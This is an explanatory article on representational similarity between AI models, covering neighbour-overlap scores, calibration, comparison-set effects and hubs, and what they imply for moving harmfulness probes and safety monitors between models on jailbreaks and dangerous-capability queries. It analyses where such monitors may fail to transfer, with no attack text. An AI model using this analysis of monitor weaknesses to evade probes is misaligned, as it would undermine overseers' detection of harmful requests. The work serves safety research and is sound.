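# Do AI models agree on which inputs are similar when the inputs are rare, adversarial or dangerous?

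## What it means for two models to agree on neighbours

An AI model turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs are near each other in that model if their lists are similar. Neighbourhood agreement is the degree to which the inputs nearest to a given input in one model are also nearest to it in another, separately trained model. Researchers have found agreement well above chance between models that differ in design, in training data and even in whether they handle pictures or text.

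The finding has a possible use in AI safety. Some tools for catching dangerous requests read a model's internal numbers, and each is built for one model. If a newer model arranges inputs in the same way, the old tool might work on it with little extra work. But a safety tool has to handle jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), questions about biological weapons, and other material that researchers did not set out to sample when they measured the agreement. Whether the models also agree on those inputs has to be tested separately.

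### Activations, probes and monitors

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every token (a word or a fragment of one). These vectors are called activations, or representations. Researchers commonly average them over the tokens to get one vector per layer for the whole prompt. Within one model, text with similar meanings tends to have nearby vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of "dog", whose vector lies near those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

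A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmfulness, from an activation. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. To train one, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations and fits the weights. A monitor is the wider system that checks a model in use and raises an alarm. It may contain a probe, or it may consist of a second language model that reads the text going in and out.

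A probe's weights can't be used directly in another model, because the thousandth number in one model's vector has no counterpart in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. To move a probe, an engineer needs a map from one model's activations to the other's, fitted on inputs run through both models. If the two models arrange some family of prompts differently, there is little reason to trust a map fitted on other prompts for that family. Neighbourhood agreement is therefore evidence that one precondition for transfer is met. It doesn't guarantee transfer, because two models can share every neighbour while a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in one model and only a curved boundary does so in the other.

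### The mutual kNN score

Since vectors from two models do not compare directly, researchers compare the company that an input keeps. The usual measure is the mutual kNN score (kNN for "k nearest neighbours"), in the version that Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adapted from earlier measures. Take a comparison set of n inputs and run them all through models A and B. For each input i, list the k other inputs whose vectors lie closest to it in model A, and call the list N_A(i). Do the same in model B to get N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

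s = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It runs from 0 to 1. Only membership of the lists counts; the order of the neighbours and their distances play no part.

Suppose the comparison set contains six prompts and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each activation be a single number, so every prompt has a position on a line.

| Prompt | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
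|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 0 | rice, soup | 0 | rice, soup | 2 |
| Cook rice | 1 | egg, soup | 3 | soup, egg | 2 |
| Make soup | 2 | rice, egg | 5 | rice, egg | 2 |
| Pick a lock | 5 | soup, rice | 18 | Spanish, French | 0 |
| Translate into French | 10 | Spanish, lock | 12 | Spanish, lock | 2 |
| Translate into Spanish | 11 | French, lock | 14 | French, lock | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, so s = 0.83. They agree perfectly on five of the prompts but share no neighbours for the lock-picking prompt, which model A places beside cooking and model B beside translation. A high average over a whole comparison set can therefore hide disagreement about the very input that a safety tool is meant to catch.

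A second form of the score, intersection over union (J), divides the overlap by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists. Huh and colleagues divide by k in their formal definition, but a descriptive table in the same paper calls the measure intersection over union, so it is worth checking which form a published number uses. For a single input, if the lists share a fraction s of their k members, they contain 2k − sk distinct inputs, so J = s/(2 − s) and s = 2J/(1 + J). One shared neighbour out of two gives 0.50 in the first form and 0.33 in the second.

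When s is an average over inputs, the average of J lies between s/(2 − s) and s. It is close to s/(2 − s) when all inputs have about the same overlap. In the example above, where each input's neighbours overlap completely or not at all, the formula gives 0.71 but the average of J is 0.83.

### The convergence claim and its first evidence

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, datasets and kinds of data, and that greater scale drives this convergence. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

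One of their experiments compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scene images, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10). They grouped the models by how many of 19 standard image tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks were more alike than those that solved fewer.

The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models. A language model trained only on text cannot process a picture, so the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model. They then checked whether the picture's neighbours were also the caption's neighbours, again with k = 10. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score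 higher against the vision models.

The highest score was 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Measured as intersection over union, the same overlap could score as low as 0.09. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

The number may be too low because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues tried longer, more detailed captions on a different image collection, agreement rose. Two language models reading the same prompt would not have this problem. The number may also be too high. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and texts contain very similar information by design, unlike most data in the world. Neither experiment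 compares two language models, which is the comparison that matters most to anyone who wants to move a text probe between them.

Huh and colleagues chose nearest neighbours partly because they had found only a very weak trend with the main alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. They considered this too strict because it may not matter how similarly a model represents two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

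### Chance level and calibration

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score two unrelated models would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that for several popular measures this baseline depends on the size of the models. This makes those measures harder to use as evidence for the hypothesis, which says that models' representations become more alike as the models grow.

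Width, the length of the activation vectors, is one source of the trouble. CKA uses the correlations between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. For two unrelated models with widths d_A and d_B, the expected sum of the squared covariances is d_A × d_B/(n − 1) for standardised data from n inputs. The chance level of CKA is therefore above zero, and it grows roughly as width divided by the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, measured CKA approaches 1 as width increases, whatever the true similarity. In a space with enough dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two tables of similarities look alike.

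Depth adds to the inflation when researchers keep the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models of 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, and the highest of 1,024 noisy scores will exceed their average even if the models share nothing. Gröger and colleagues bound the excess by a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. The growth is slow, but it still gives higher scores to deeper models, which also tend to be wider.

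The mutual kNN score suffers much less from this problem. If two models are unrelated, their neighbour lists for a given input are like two random draws of k items from the other n − 1. Two such draws share k²/(n − 1) items on average, and dividing by k gives a chance level of k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. For the Wikipedia experiment, chance is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, so the top score of 0.16 is about sixteen times chance, without correcting for having picked the best pair of layers. For the six prompts above, chance is 2/5, so the score of 0.83 is only about twice chance.

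To put all the measures on one footing, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score against shuffled data:

1. Compute the score on the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the pairing, so that the picture of a bridge goes with the caption of a bird, and compute the score again. The arrangement inside each model stays as it was; only the correspondence between the models is gone.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that about 95% of all the scores do not exceed.
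4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s falls below τ.

For example, if the threshold were 0.02, a raw score of 0.16 would become 0.14. When the reported score is the maximum over layers, the calibration applies the same shuffle to every layer and sets the threshold from the maxima of the shuffled scores, so it also accounts for selecting the highest score.

They then repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 204 pairs of models, drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision models, and tested how closely each measure correlated with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.65 to about zero for a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples. For the mutual kNN score, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. CKA and the kNN score differed in the same way when 1,024 videos replaced the pictures, though the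 trend emerged only with the larger video models.

CKA similarity no longer showed a trend with ability, but all 204 pairs stayed above chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but that there is little evidence of the whole arrangement converging.

Gröger and colleagues found that the models agreed on which inputs were close but not on how close they were. To test the distances, they used a version of CKA tuned so narrowly that only very close inputs count and their exact distances matter. Raw scores were near 1.0, but after calibration they dropped to about zero, and most model pairs' scores did not differ detectably from chance.

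Calibration by shuffling assumes that any input could trade places with any other, which is a particular problem for harmful prompts. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data needs a restricted shuffle, such as one within each group. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks written from a single template, both models may place those 50 in a tight clump because the wording repeats. Even if the models arranged the clump in unrelated ways, its members would on average share 10/49 of their ten nearest neighbours, or about 0.20. That is twenty times the chance level for the full set and higher than the best score Huh and colleagues reported. A study that shuffled across all 1,000 prompts would therefore record strong agreement on the jailbreaks, even though the models agreed only that the 50 belong together.

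### What the autumn 2026 papers change

Two papers from September and October 2026 dispute how far the convergence extends. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing kNN with CKA mixes up two differences, because the kNN score is local and ignores distances while CKA is global and uses them. They added a measure that is global and ignores distances. For each model, they computed the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length, and then counted the links that two models share. On the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 204 model pairs, tree overlap also grew with model capacity after calibration.

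They then gave shared neighbours less weight the more their distances differed between the models. The kNN score kept 86% of its value under a lenient rule, 39% under a rule that cuts the weight of a 10% mismatch to a bit over a third, and 6% under a rule ten times stricter than that. Tree overlap fell by similar proportions, and the growth with capacity flattened out for both measures.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, are sceptical of both earlier readings. Every spanning tree links each input to its single nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the pairs they studied. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the kNN score with k = 1. They also attribute the collapse of the CKA trend at least partly to calibrating a maximum taken over layers. On the LLaMA-1 language models, this step changed the trend from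 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign at a fixed middle or final layer. They consider global convergence an open question. They add that a fixed k tests a finer scale as the comparison set grows, which affects every comparison between studies.

Agreement on which inputs are neighbours holds up reasonably well, at least for the inputs tested, but agreement on distances does not. A safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever a prompt is further than some cut-off from every familiar one relies on distances. There is little reason to expect that cut-off to work for a new model, even one that ranks the neighbours in the same order.

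### Rare, out-of-distribution, adversarial and safety-critical inputs

Discussions of whether agreement holds on "unusual" inputs tend to run together four properties that can occur separately.

A rare input is one whose kind seldom appears in training or evaluation data. For example, a question about the grammar of a language with two hundred speakers is rare but harmless. Huh and colleagues explain convergence by arguing that each training example and each task rules out some possible representations, so that with enough examples and tasks, few remain. If that is right, the pressure to converge should be weakest where examples are few. They did not test this, and their hypothesis as stated assumes information-rich inputs and high-capacity models.

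Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the model or tool in question, because the term means that the input is unlike that model's or tool's training data. An everyday question in Swahili is out of distribution for a probe trained only on English prompts, though the model it is attached to may have been trained on millions of Swahili sentences.

An adversarial input is one built to make a model fail, and jailbreaks are the adversarial inputs of most concern for language models. Some jailbreaks are gibberish, while others are polite stories with a hidden request. One that spreads online may become common and end up in the training data of later models. An attacker usually develops a jailbreak against one model, so it may shift the prompt's activation in that model and leave it roughly in place in others. The models could then disagree about the prompt's neighbours. Some jailbreaks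 work on several models, however, so the shift may not be limited to the target.

A safety-critical input is one on which a wrong response or a missed alarm could do serious harm, regardless of how the input is worded or how common it is. This includes dangerous-capability queries, which request knowledge that could help somebody cause mass casualties. A request for bomb-making instructions can be short, plain and common. A question about growing a dangerous pathogen may read much like one from a microbiology course, and its nearest neighbours in any competent model may well be harmless questions. A probe transferred between two models could then fail because they draw the fine distinction between dangerous and harmless questions differently, even though both represent that region of inputs well.

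So a result on one kind of input is only limited evidence about the others. Models with low agreement on rare molecules may still agree about plainly worded requests for weapons, and high agreement on everyday harmful requests may not hold under a jailbreak.

The founding studies did not select inputs for being rare, adversarial or dangerous. Huh and colleagues used scene photographs and Wikipedia pictures with captions. Gröger and colleagues reused the Wikipedia pairs and added the videos. Wikipedia covers obscure subjects and some dangerous ones, so the 1,024 pairs may well include a few rare or sensitive items, but the headline scores are averages over the whole set. If ten of those pairs had no neighbours in common and the rest averaged 0.16, the overall score would still round to 0.16. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models at the University of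 Chicago, told Quanta Magazine, "Who knows what would happen if you did some weirder dataset?"

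## How the comparison set changes the score

A neighbour list can only contain inputs that are in the comparison set. In a set of a thousand Wikipedia pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a rare beetle may be a few other insects, some flowers and a frog, because the set holds nothing closer. In a set of a million, all ten may be beetles. The score can therefore be very different even with the same models and photograph. This matters for unusual inputs because a researcher can test a dangerous prompt among everyday prompts or among hundreds of similar ones, and the two tests measure different things.

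### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reran the picture-and-caption experiment of Huh and colleagues with much larger comparison sets. They kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries (the inputs whose neighbours they looked up) and changed only the pool they searched. The pool was first the 1,024 pairs themselves, then a million Wikipedia pairs, and finally 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. Their main vision model was DINOv2 and their main language model was OpenLLaMA-3B.

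At k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which means that about 59 of the 1,024 pictures had the same nearest neighbour as their captions in the smallest set and about one did in the largest. Moving to LAION changes the kind of item as well as the number, but the score had already dropped steeply at a million Wikipedia pairs.

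Their explanation is that two models can pick the same neighbour in a sparse set because nothing closer exists. If the query is a picture of a car and the set contains only one other car, both models will probably choose it, however differently they arrange cars. Once the set contains thousands of cars, the vision model may choose one in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but the score counts them as a mismatch. The measured similarities fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 when the set grew to a million, and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

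To check whether the fall was specific to image-text pairs, Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. OpenLLaMA-3B and its larger sibling OpenLLaMA-13B had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every set size. For two sizes of DINOv2, the figure was 35% to 45%. DINOv2 and CLIP, a vision model trained differently, agreed less often. Over a range of set sizes in which image-text agreement shrank about fiftyfold, agreement within one kind of data shrank by at most half.

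This result is the most encouraging in the paper for anyone who wants to move a text probe between language models, but the two models came from one family. The paper's closest evidence across families comes from another experiment, in which six language models read long captions of photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes of object. Within each class, the models' rankings of which captions were closer together correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. A language model wrote those captions in fluent prose about dogs, trucks and other everyday things, so they test whether models agree on fine distinctions but not whether they agree on unusual text.

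Koepke and colleagues also tested more mundane explanations for the fall in the image-text score. The fall persisted when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each set size, when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, and when they used other vision and language models. Video-text and audio-text pairs showed the same pattern in sets of up to 100,000 items. They had removed duplicate pictures and captions beforehand, since a duplicate gives both models an easy match. Even so, most of the matches that remain in their large-set examples are near-duplicates that the filter missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels.

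The score of 0.008 is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but that ratio is for one million items, where chance is 0.00001. For 15 million, chance is about 0.0000007 and the ratio is nearer 12,000. They don't consider the ratio the main issue. Two identical models would share all their neighbours at any set size, so two models that share under 1% have not converged, even if that much overlap is very unlikely by chance.

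### Whether the surviving agreement is local

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the set. When Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours, at 1% of the set as the set grew (10,000 neighbours in a set of a million), image-text agreement stayed level. Huh and colleagues had reported that stronger language models agree more with vision models. With a million items, this trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the set.

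Koepke and colleagues dispute Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models share local neighbourhoods. That conclusion came from a test on 1,024 items with k = 10 nearest neighbours, which Koepke and colleagues argue can detect only broad categories. If so, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration and the "global" agreement that lost its trend would both reflect the same coarse overlap.

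Suppose two models sort the 1,024 pairs into the same 14 topics of about 73 items each, but arrange the items within each topic in unrelated ways. An item's ten nearest neighbours all come from the 72 others in its topic, so the two models' lists share on average 10/72 of their members, or 0.14, which is about the score Koepke and colleagues measured. If k, the number of neighbours, grows in proportion to the set, the score stays at 0.14, which also matches the data. So agreement on a handful of topics would be enough to produce both the score on the small set and its stability when k is kept at 1% of the set.

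If the models agreed only on 14 broad topics, the score at 15 million items, with k fixed at 10, would be about 0.00001. The measured score is 0.008, which is hundreds of times higher. To reach 0.008 by grouping alone, the models would have to agree on about 12,000 groups of 1,250 items each. Leftover near-duplicates may account for part of the measured score. But if most of it doesn't come from duplicates, the image and caption models agree on much more than a few broad topics, though much less than two language models do.

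One of Koepke's own results also fits less well with the idea that image and text models agree mainly on coarse categories. On ImageNet, they ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Over the whole collection, image-text agreement was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single classes, where only fine differences are left, it was 77% to 85%. If the models agreed on categories and little else, we would expect the within-class figure to be lower.

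The conference version of the paper by Gröger and colleagues does not mention the size of the comparison set in its discussion of limitations. They count it as a strength of neighbour measures that a researcher can keep k the same across experiments, whereas a model's width is set by its design. Koepke's results support Shi and colleagues' point that keeping k fixed doesn't keep the scale fixed. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a study of models for medical images, makes the same point.

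Koepke and colleagues also object that the original Wikipedia captions are so terse that they limit how much agreement anyone can measure. On the same pictures, image-text agreement is substantially higher with richer captions. Gröger and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the amount of agreement while overstating how fine-grained it was.

### A rare prompt among ordinary prompts and among its own kind

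Suppose two models both group a question about growing a dangerous pathogen with biology prompts, but agree on nothing else about it. In a set of 1,000 everyday prompts, of which 12 concern biology, each model picks the question's ten nearest neighbours from those 12. Two random choices of ten from 12 share 8.3 on average, so the question scores 0.83. If the set instead contains 2,000 other microbiology questions, the same limited agreement means the models share on average 10/2,000 of their neighbours, and the question scores 0.005.

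The score among ordinary prompts shows whether the models place a dangerous biology question in the same broad region. That may be enough for a filter that sends every biology question to a stricter check. But a monitor for dangerous capabilities has to separate the question from harmless ones about the same organism. The ordinary set contains no such questions, so only a set with many similar questions can test whether both models make that distinction.

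A low score in the dense set removes one reason to expect a probe to transfer, but it does not show that transfer will fail. One model may arrange microbiology questions by organism and the other by laboratory technique, so that they choose different neighbours. Both may still have a direction in their activations along which dangerous questions score higher than harmless ones, and a probe needs only that direction.

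Sparse sets can also make agreement look worse than it is. If a prompt is unlike everything in the set, its distances to hundreds of candidates may be almost equal, so small differences between the models decide which ten count as its nearest neighbours. Two models could both place the prompt far from everything and still share almost none of those neighbours. A low score on rare prompts in an ordinary set is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports how far away the neighbours were.

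Adding items to a normal mutual kNN test changes both the candidates for each neighbor list and the inputs over which the score is averaged. To separate these effects, Koepke and colleagues recommend keeping the queries fixed and changing only the set around them. A researcher could use 200 rare prompts as the fixed queries, start with an ordinary comparison set, add more prompts of the rare kind in stages, and plot the score at each stage. If the score falls as steeply as in the image-text case, the early agreement was coarse. If it stays nearly level, as it did for the two OpenLLaMA models, the models also agree on fine distinctions.

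They also built a version of the score that holds the size of the region fixed instead of the number of neighbours:

1. For each query and each model, record the similarity to the k-th nearest of the other queries, and keep this value as a cut-off.
2. Enlarge the comparison set.
3. In each model, list every item at least as similar to the query as the cut-off. The list may now have hundreds of members.
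4. Divide the number of items on both lists by the number on either.

On ImageNet, this version stayed stable as the set grew from one image per class to 49, while the ordinary fixed-k score fell. It lets researchers compare coarse agreement across sparse and dense sets. But by design it can't detect disagreement finer than its cut-off, so a safety study would benefit from reporting the fixed-k score as well.

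A paper that publishes a score should report at least k, the size of the comparison set and what the set contains. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026), for example, compares models on paired images of the same objects from two sky surveys. It looks for neighbours only among 3,277 held-out objects and reports the resulting chance level, 0.0031. If it had searched all 16,384 objects, chance would have been 0.0006, so a reader who didn't know which set it used could misjudge the score relative to chance by a factor of five.

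### Group membership and shuffling within groups

Harmful prompts usually enter a comparison set as a group, taken from a collection built for safety tests. Belonging to that group is enough to raise their score, as with the 50 templated jailbreaks in the earlier example. Suppose 200 of 2,000 prompts are harmful, k = 10, and two models agree only that the harmful ones belong together. The harmful prompts then score 10/199 (0.050), ten times the chance level of 10/1,999 (0.005).

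Belonging to a group of g inputs gives a score of k/(g − 1) if the group has more than k members. In a smaller group, the other members fill only part of each input's list, and each shared member adds 1/k to the score. The effect is largest when the group has exactly k + 1 members, because each input's list then consists of the other k members.

| Group size in a set of 2,000 | Score from membership alone (k = 10) | Multiple of chance |
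|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 2 |

The rarer a kind of input is in the comparison set, the more its score can depend on whether both models separate that kind from the rest, at least down to about a dozen examples. If a researcher adds 11 prompts about nerve agents to an everyday set and finds perfect agreement on them, the result may show only that both models separate nerve agents from other topics.

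Koepke and colleagues' comparison of pairs of vision models on ImageNet shows this effect. With one image per class, scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. With 20 images per class, they rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because each model could fill its list with other images of the same class. If every list contained only such images, class membership alone would give a score of 10/19, or 0.53. Rescaling the higher scores so that 0.53 counts as zero gives 0.43 to 0.62, close to the range for one image per class. On this rough calculation, all of the apparent gain comes from the classes.

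The composition of the set can also lower a score. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues paired each caption with up to 12 generated images. The vision model's nearest-neighbor lists filled with other images of the same caption, while the language model's lists still contained captions of other pictures. Agreement at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, though CKA hardly changed. Two language models that read the same prompts do not have this problem, because any paraphrases are available to both.

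Subtracting the ordinary chance level does not remove the effect of groups on the score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for instance, compares families of language models on their nearest words and rescales the score so that zero is the overlap expected when word labels are shuffled across the whole set. Two models that both group country names together score above zero even if they disagree about which countries are alike, because they do agree on the categories.

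A shuffle across all 2,000 prompts destroys the agreement on the harmful/harmless split along with everything else, so the split counts towards the final score. The remedy is the restricted shuffle that Gröger and colleagues call for, which leaves the split alone:

1. Compute the score for the harmful prompts on the true pairing.
2. Shuffle the pairing among the harmful prompts only, and separately among the harmless ones. A harmful prompt in A now goes with a random harmful prompt in B.
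3. Recompute the score. A list of ten harmful prompts in B is still a list of ten harmful prompts, but a random ten, so the expected score is 10/199.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and calibrate the true score against these values instead of those from the full shuffle.

With average baselines, used here for simplicity, a raw score of 0.12 on the harmful prompts becomes 0.116 when corrected using the full shuffle and 0.073 using the restricted one. A raw score of 0.050 becomes 0.045 using the full shuffle and zero using the restricted one.

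The procedure also works when the models separate the groups imperfectly. If a harmful prompt's list contains eight harmful and two harmless prompts in each model, the expected overlap after shuffling is 8 × 8/199 + 2 × 2/1,800, or 0.32 neighbours. Dividing by the ten neighbours in the list gives a baseline of 0.032. The shuffle produces this figure automatically, so it doesn't have to be calculated by hand.

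Choosing the groups is harder than shuffling within them. The 200 harmful prompts may consist of ten topics with 20 prompts each. At k = 10, agreement on topics alone would then give a score of 10/19, or 0.53, which would look like fine-grained agreement about harm if compared with a shuffle across all 200. Language, length and shared jailbreak wording can form groups in the same way. But the groups can't be very small, because with 11 members and k = 10, every list is the same before and after the shuffle and the test has no power. Lowering k to 3 helps by reducing the baseline for a topic of 20 prompts to 3/19, or 0.16.

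Whether to remove the group effect depends on the application. A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts relies on the split between the two groups, so agreement on that split matters if it reflects harm and not just how the harmful prompts were worded. A monitor that has to tell mildly harmful requests from catastrophic ones needs agreement within the harmful group. Reporting the score against both baselines lets readers judge each case.

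### Hubs

In a set of n inputs, each input has a list of its k nearest neighbours, so an input appears in k lists on average. In spaces with many dimensions, the number of appearances often varies greatly between inputs. A few inputs, called hubs, may appear in hundreds of lists, while many others appear in none.

Hubs arise because some inputs lie nearer the centre of the data. An input's mean squared distance to the set equals its squared distance from the centre plus a constant, so central inputs are slightly closer to the others on average. In many dimensions, most distances are nearly equal, so this small difference is enough to put a central input in many nearest-neighbour lists. Among prompts, a short, vague request such as "Can you help me with this?" might be a hub.

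The score rises if two models have the same hubs. Suppose that in a set of 2,000 prompts with k = 10, the same five prompts each appear in 60% of the lists in both models, and the lists are otherwise unrelated. The five hubs contribute 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8 shared neighbours to an average pair of lists, which gives a score of 0.18, or 36 times chance. Different hubs lower the score, because about three places in each list go to prompts that seldom appear in the other model's lists. The score then can't rise much above 0.7, even if all the remaining neighbours match.

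The usual shuffle does not correct for shared hubs, because it gives model B's vectors new labels. B's hubs then no longer coincide with A's, and the baseline drops back to k/(n − 1). It is better to compare A's list for one prompt with B's list for a different prompt, leaving all labels in place. Any overlap that remains does not depend on the particular prompt. In the example above, this baseline would be 0.18 and the apparent agreement would vanish. Drawing the second prompt from the same group as the first corrects for both hubs and group membership.

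Hubs, the prompts that appear in many other prompts' neighbour lists, are especially likely to fill the list of an isolated prompt. If a prompt's vector points in a direction unrelated to everything else in the set, its nearest neighbours depend mainly on how close each candidate lies to the centre. Two models that share hubs can then agree about the prompt's neighbours even if neither represents anything useful about its content. Shared hubs could therefore explain high agreement on strange inputs, and a researcher can check for this by counting how often each listed neighbour appears in the other lists.

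Centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every activation, should weaken hubs when closeness is measured by the angle between vectors. Before centring, vectors that point roughly along the average are very similar to nearly everything. After centring, every vector's average inner product with the set is zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that centring and then rescaling the vectors raised agreement for nearly all pairs of models and all measures, including the overlap of ten nearest neighbours. This would be expected if hubs that differ between models had been lowering the scores, but it is only indirect evidence about hubs because centring also changes other things about the arrangement. Koepke and colleagues, following Huh and colleagues, clip extreme values and scale each vector to unit length, which leaves a common offset largely in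 place.

### Whether similarity on one dataset predicts similarity on another

All of these effects could change the absolute scores but leave the ranking of model pairs intact. If models A and B agree more than A and C on ordinary data, they may also agree more on unusual data. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested this for vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed the similarity of every pair of 64 models on each of 23 image datasets, then measured how well the 2,016 pair similarities on one dataset correlated with those on another.

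The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the average suggests that model pairs' similarities on one dataset typically account for a little over half of the variation in their similarities on another. The ranking of model pairs therefore carries over to a useful degree, but the similarity values do not. Ciernik and colleagues are referring to those values when they conclude that similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity tended to keep it, and pairs in the middle moved most.

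The exceptions were close-up aircraft photographs and two medical collections, retinal scans and microscope images of tissue, which were inconsistent with almost every other dataset. Ciernik and colleagues attribute this to their distinctive visual structure. For everyday photographs of varied objects, models' similarity on one dataset was a good predictor of their similarity on another. High similarity on everyday pictures is therefore least reliable as a guide to similarity on unusual ones, though the medical collections also disagreed with each other and cannot represent unusual images in general.

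The training task mattered more than the model's size or design. Models that learn from images alone, without labels, had the most consistent similarities. The least consistent comparisons were between models trained to assign labels and models trained to match images with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that both of these kinds of model learn features tied to the categories in their training data, which carry over poorly to images outside those categories. If this hypothesis is right, shared training categories could make two models agree on familiar inputs without making them agree on unfamiliar ones.

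The study used CKA instead of neighbour overlap, which limits its evidence about neighbours, although average similarities under a more local version of CKA correlated strongly with the main results. Another limitation is that raw CKA rises with the width of the models, as Gröger and colleagues showed. Two wide models may therefore look similar on every dataset because of their width alone, which would make the rankings seem more consistent than they are.

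Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models that perform equally well on a dataset have similar representations of it. On datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers or pets, they mostly did. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, the link between performance and similarity was weak, and many pairs of models classified the images well but had low similarity.

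## Perturbed and adversarial images

An average over a whole dataset can hide disagreement on the few inputs that matter most to a safety tool, so it helps to score each input separately. The mutual kNN score can do this, but with k = 10 each input's score can only change in steps of 0.1. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) proposed a finer score in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* and used it in an early direct test of whether models, in this case small image classifiers, agree less on altered and adversarial inputs.

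### A score for a single input

The score compares how an input relates to all the other inputs in each model. For input i, in a set of N inputs:

1. Run the whole set through models A and B, and subtract each model's average vector from its activations.
2. In model A, take the inner product of input i's vector with every vector in the set (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products). The result is a list of N similarities, K_A(i).
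3. Do the same in model B to get K_B(i).
4. Take the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

p(i) = K_A(i) · K_B(i) / (‖K_A(i)‖ ‖K_B(i)‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated. Both lists have N entries regardless of the models' widths, so the score works for models of different sizes. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations doesn't change the score. Its average over inputs was almost equal to CKA in every case that Kolling and colleagues tried.

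The score uses similarities to the whole set, not only to the nearest inputs, so its link to neighbour overlap has to be tested empirically. Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher scores shared a larger fraction of their nearest neighbours. This held for three network designs, two image collections, two distance measures and neighbourhoods of up to a fifth of the set.

The score ranks inputs by neighbour overlap, but its value can be very different from the overlap. Suppose a set holds ten classes of 1,000 images each, and both models place each class in a tight clump, with all clumps equally far apart. Inside the clumps, the two models arrange the images in unrelated ways. An image that both models put with the cats then scores close to 1, although its two lists of ten nearest neighbours share on average only 10/999 of their members, or about 0.01. If model A puts the image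 with the cats and model B puts it with the dogs, the score is −0.11. If B instead puts it halfway between the cats and the dogs, the score is 0.67.

Real classifiers come fairly close to this picture. Kolling and colleagues took activations from the last layer before the output and found that individual numbers in that layer were highly specialised for particular classes. A high score there may mostly reflect two networks agreeing on the class, which is the group effect described above for comparison sets.

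### What an average over inputs hides

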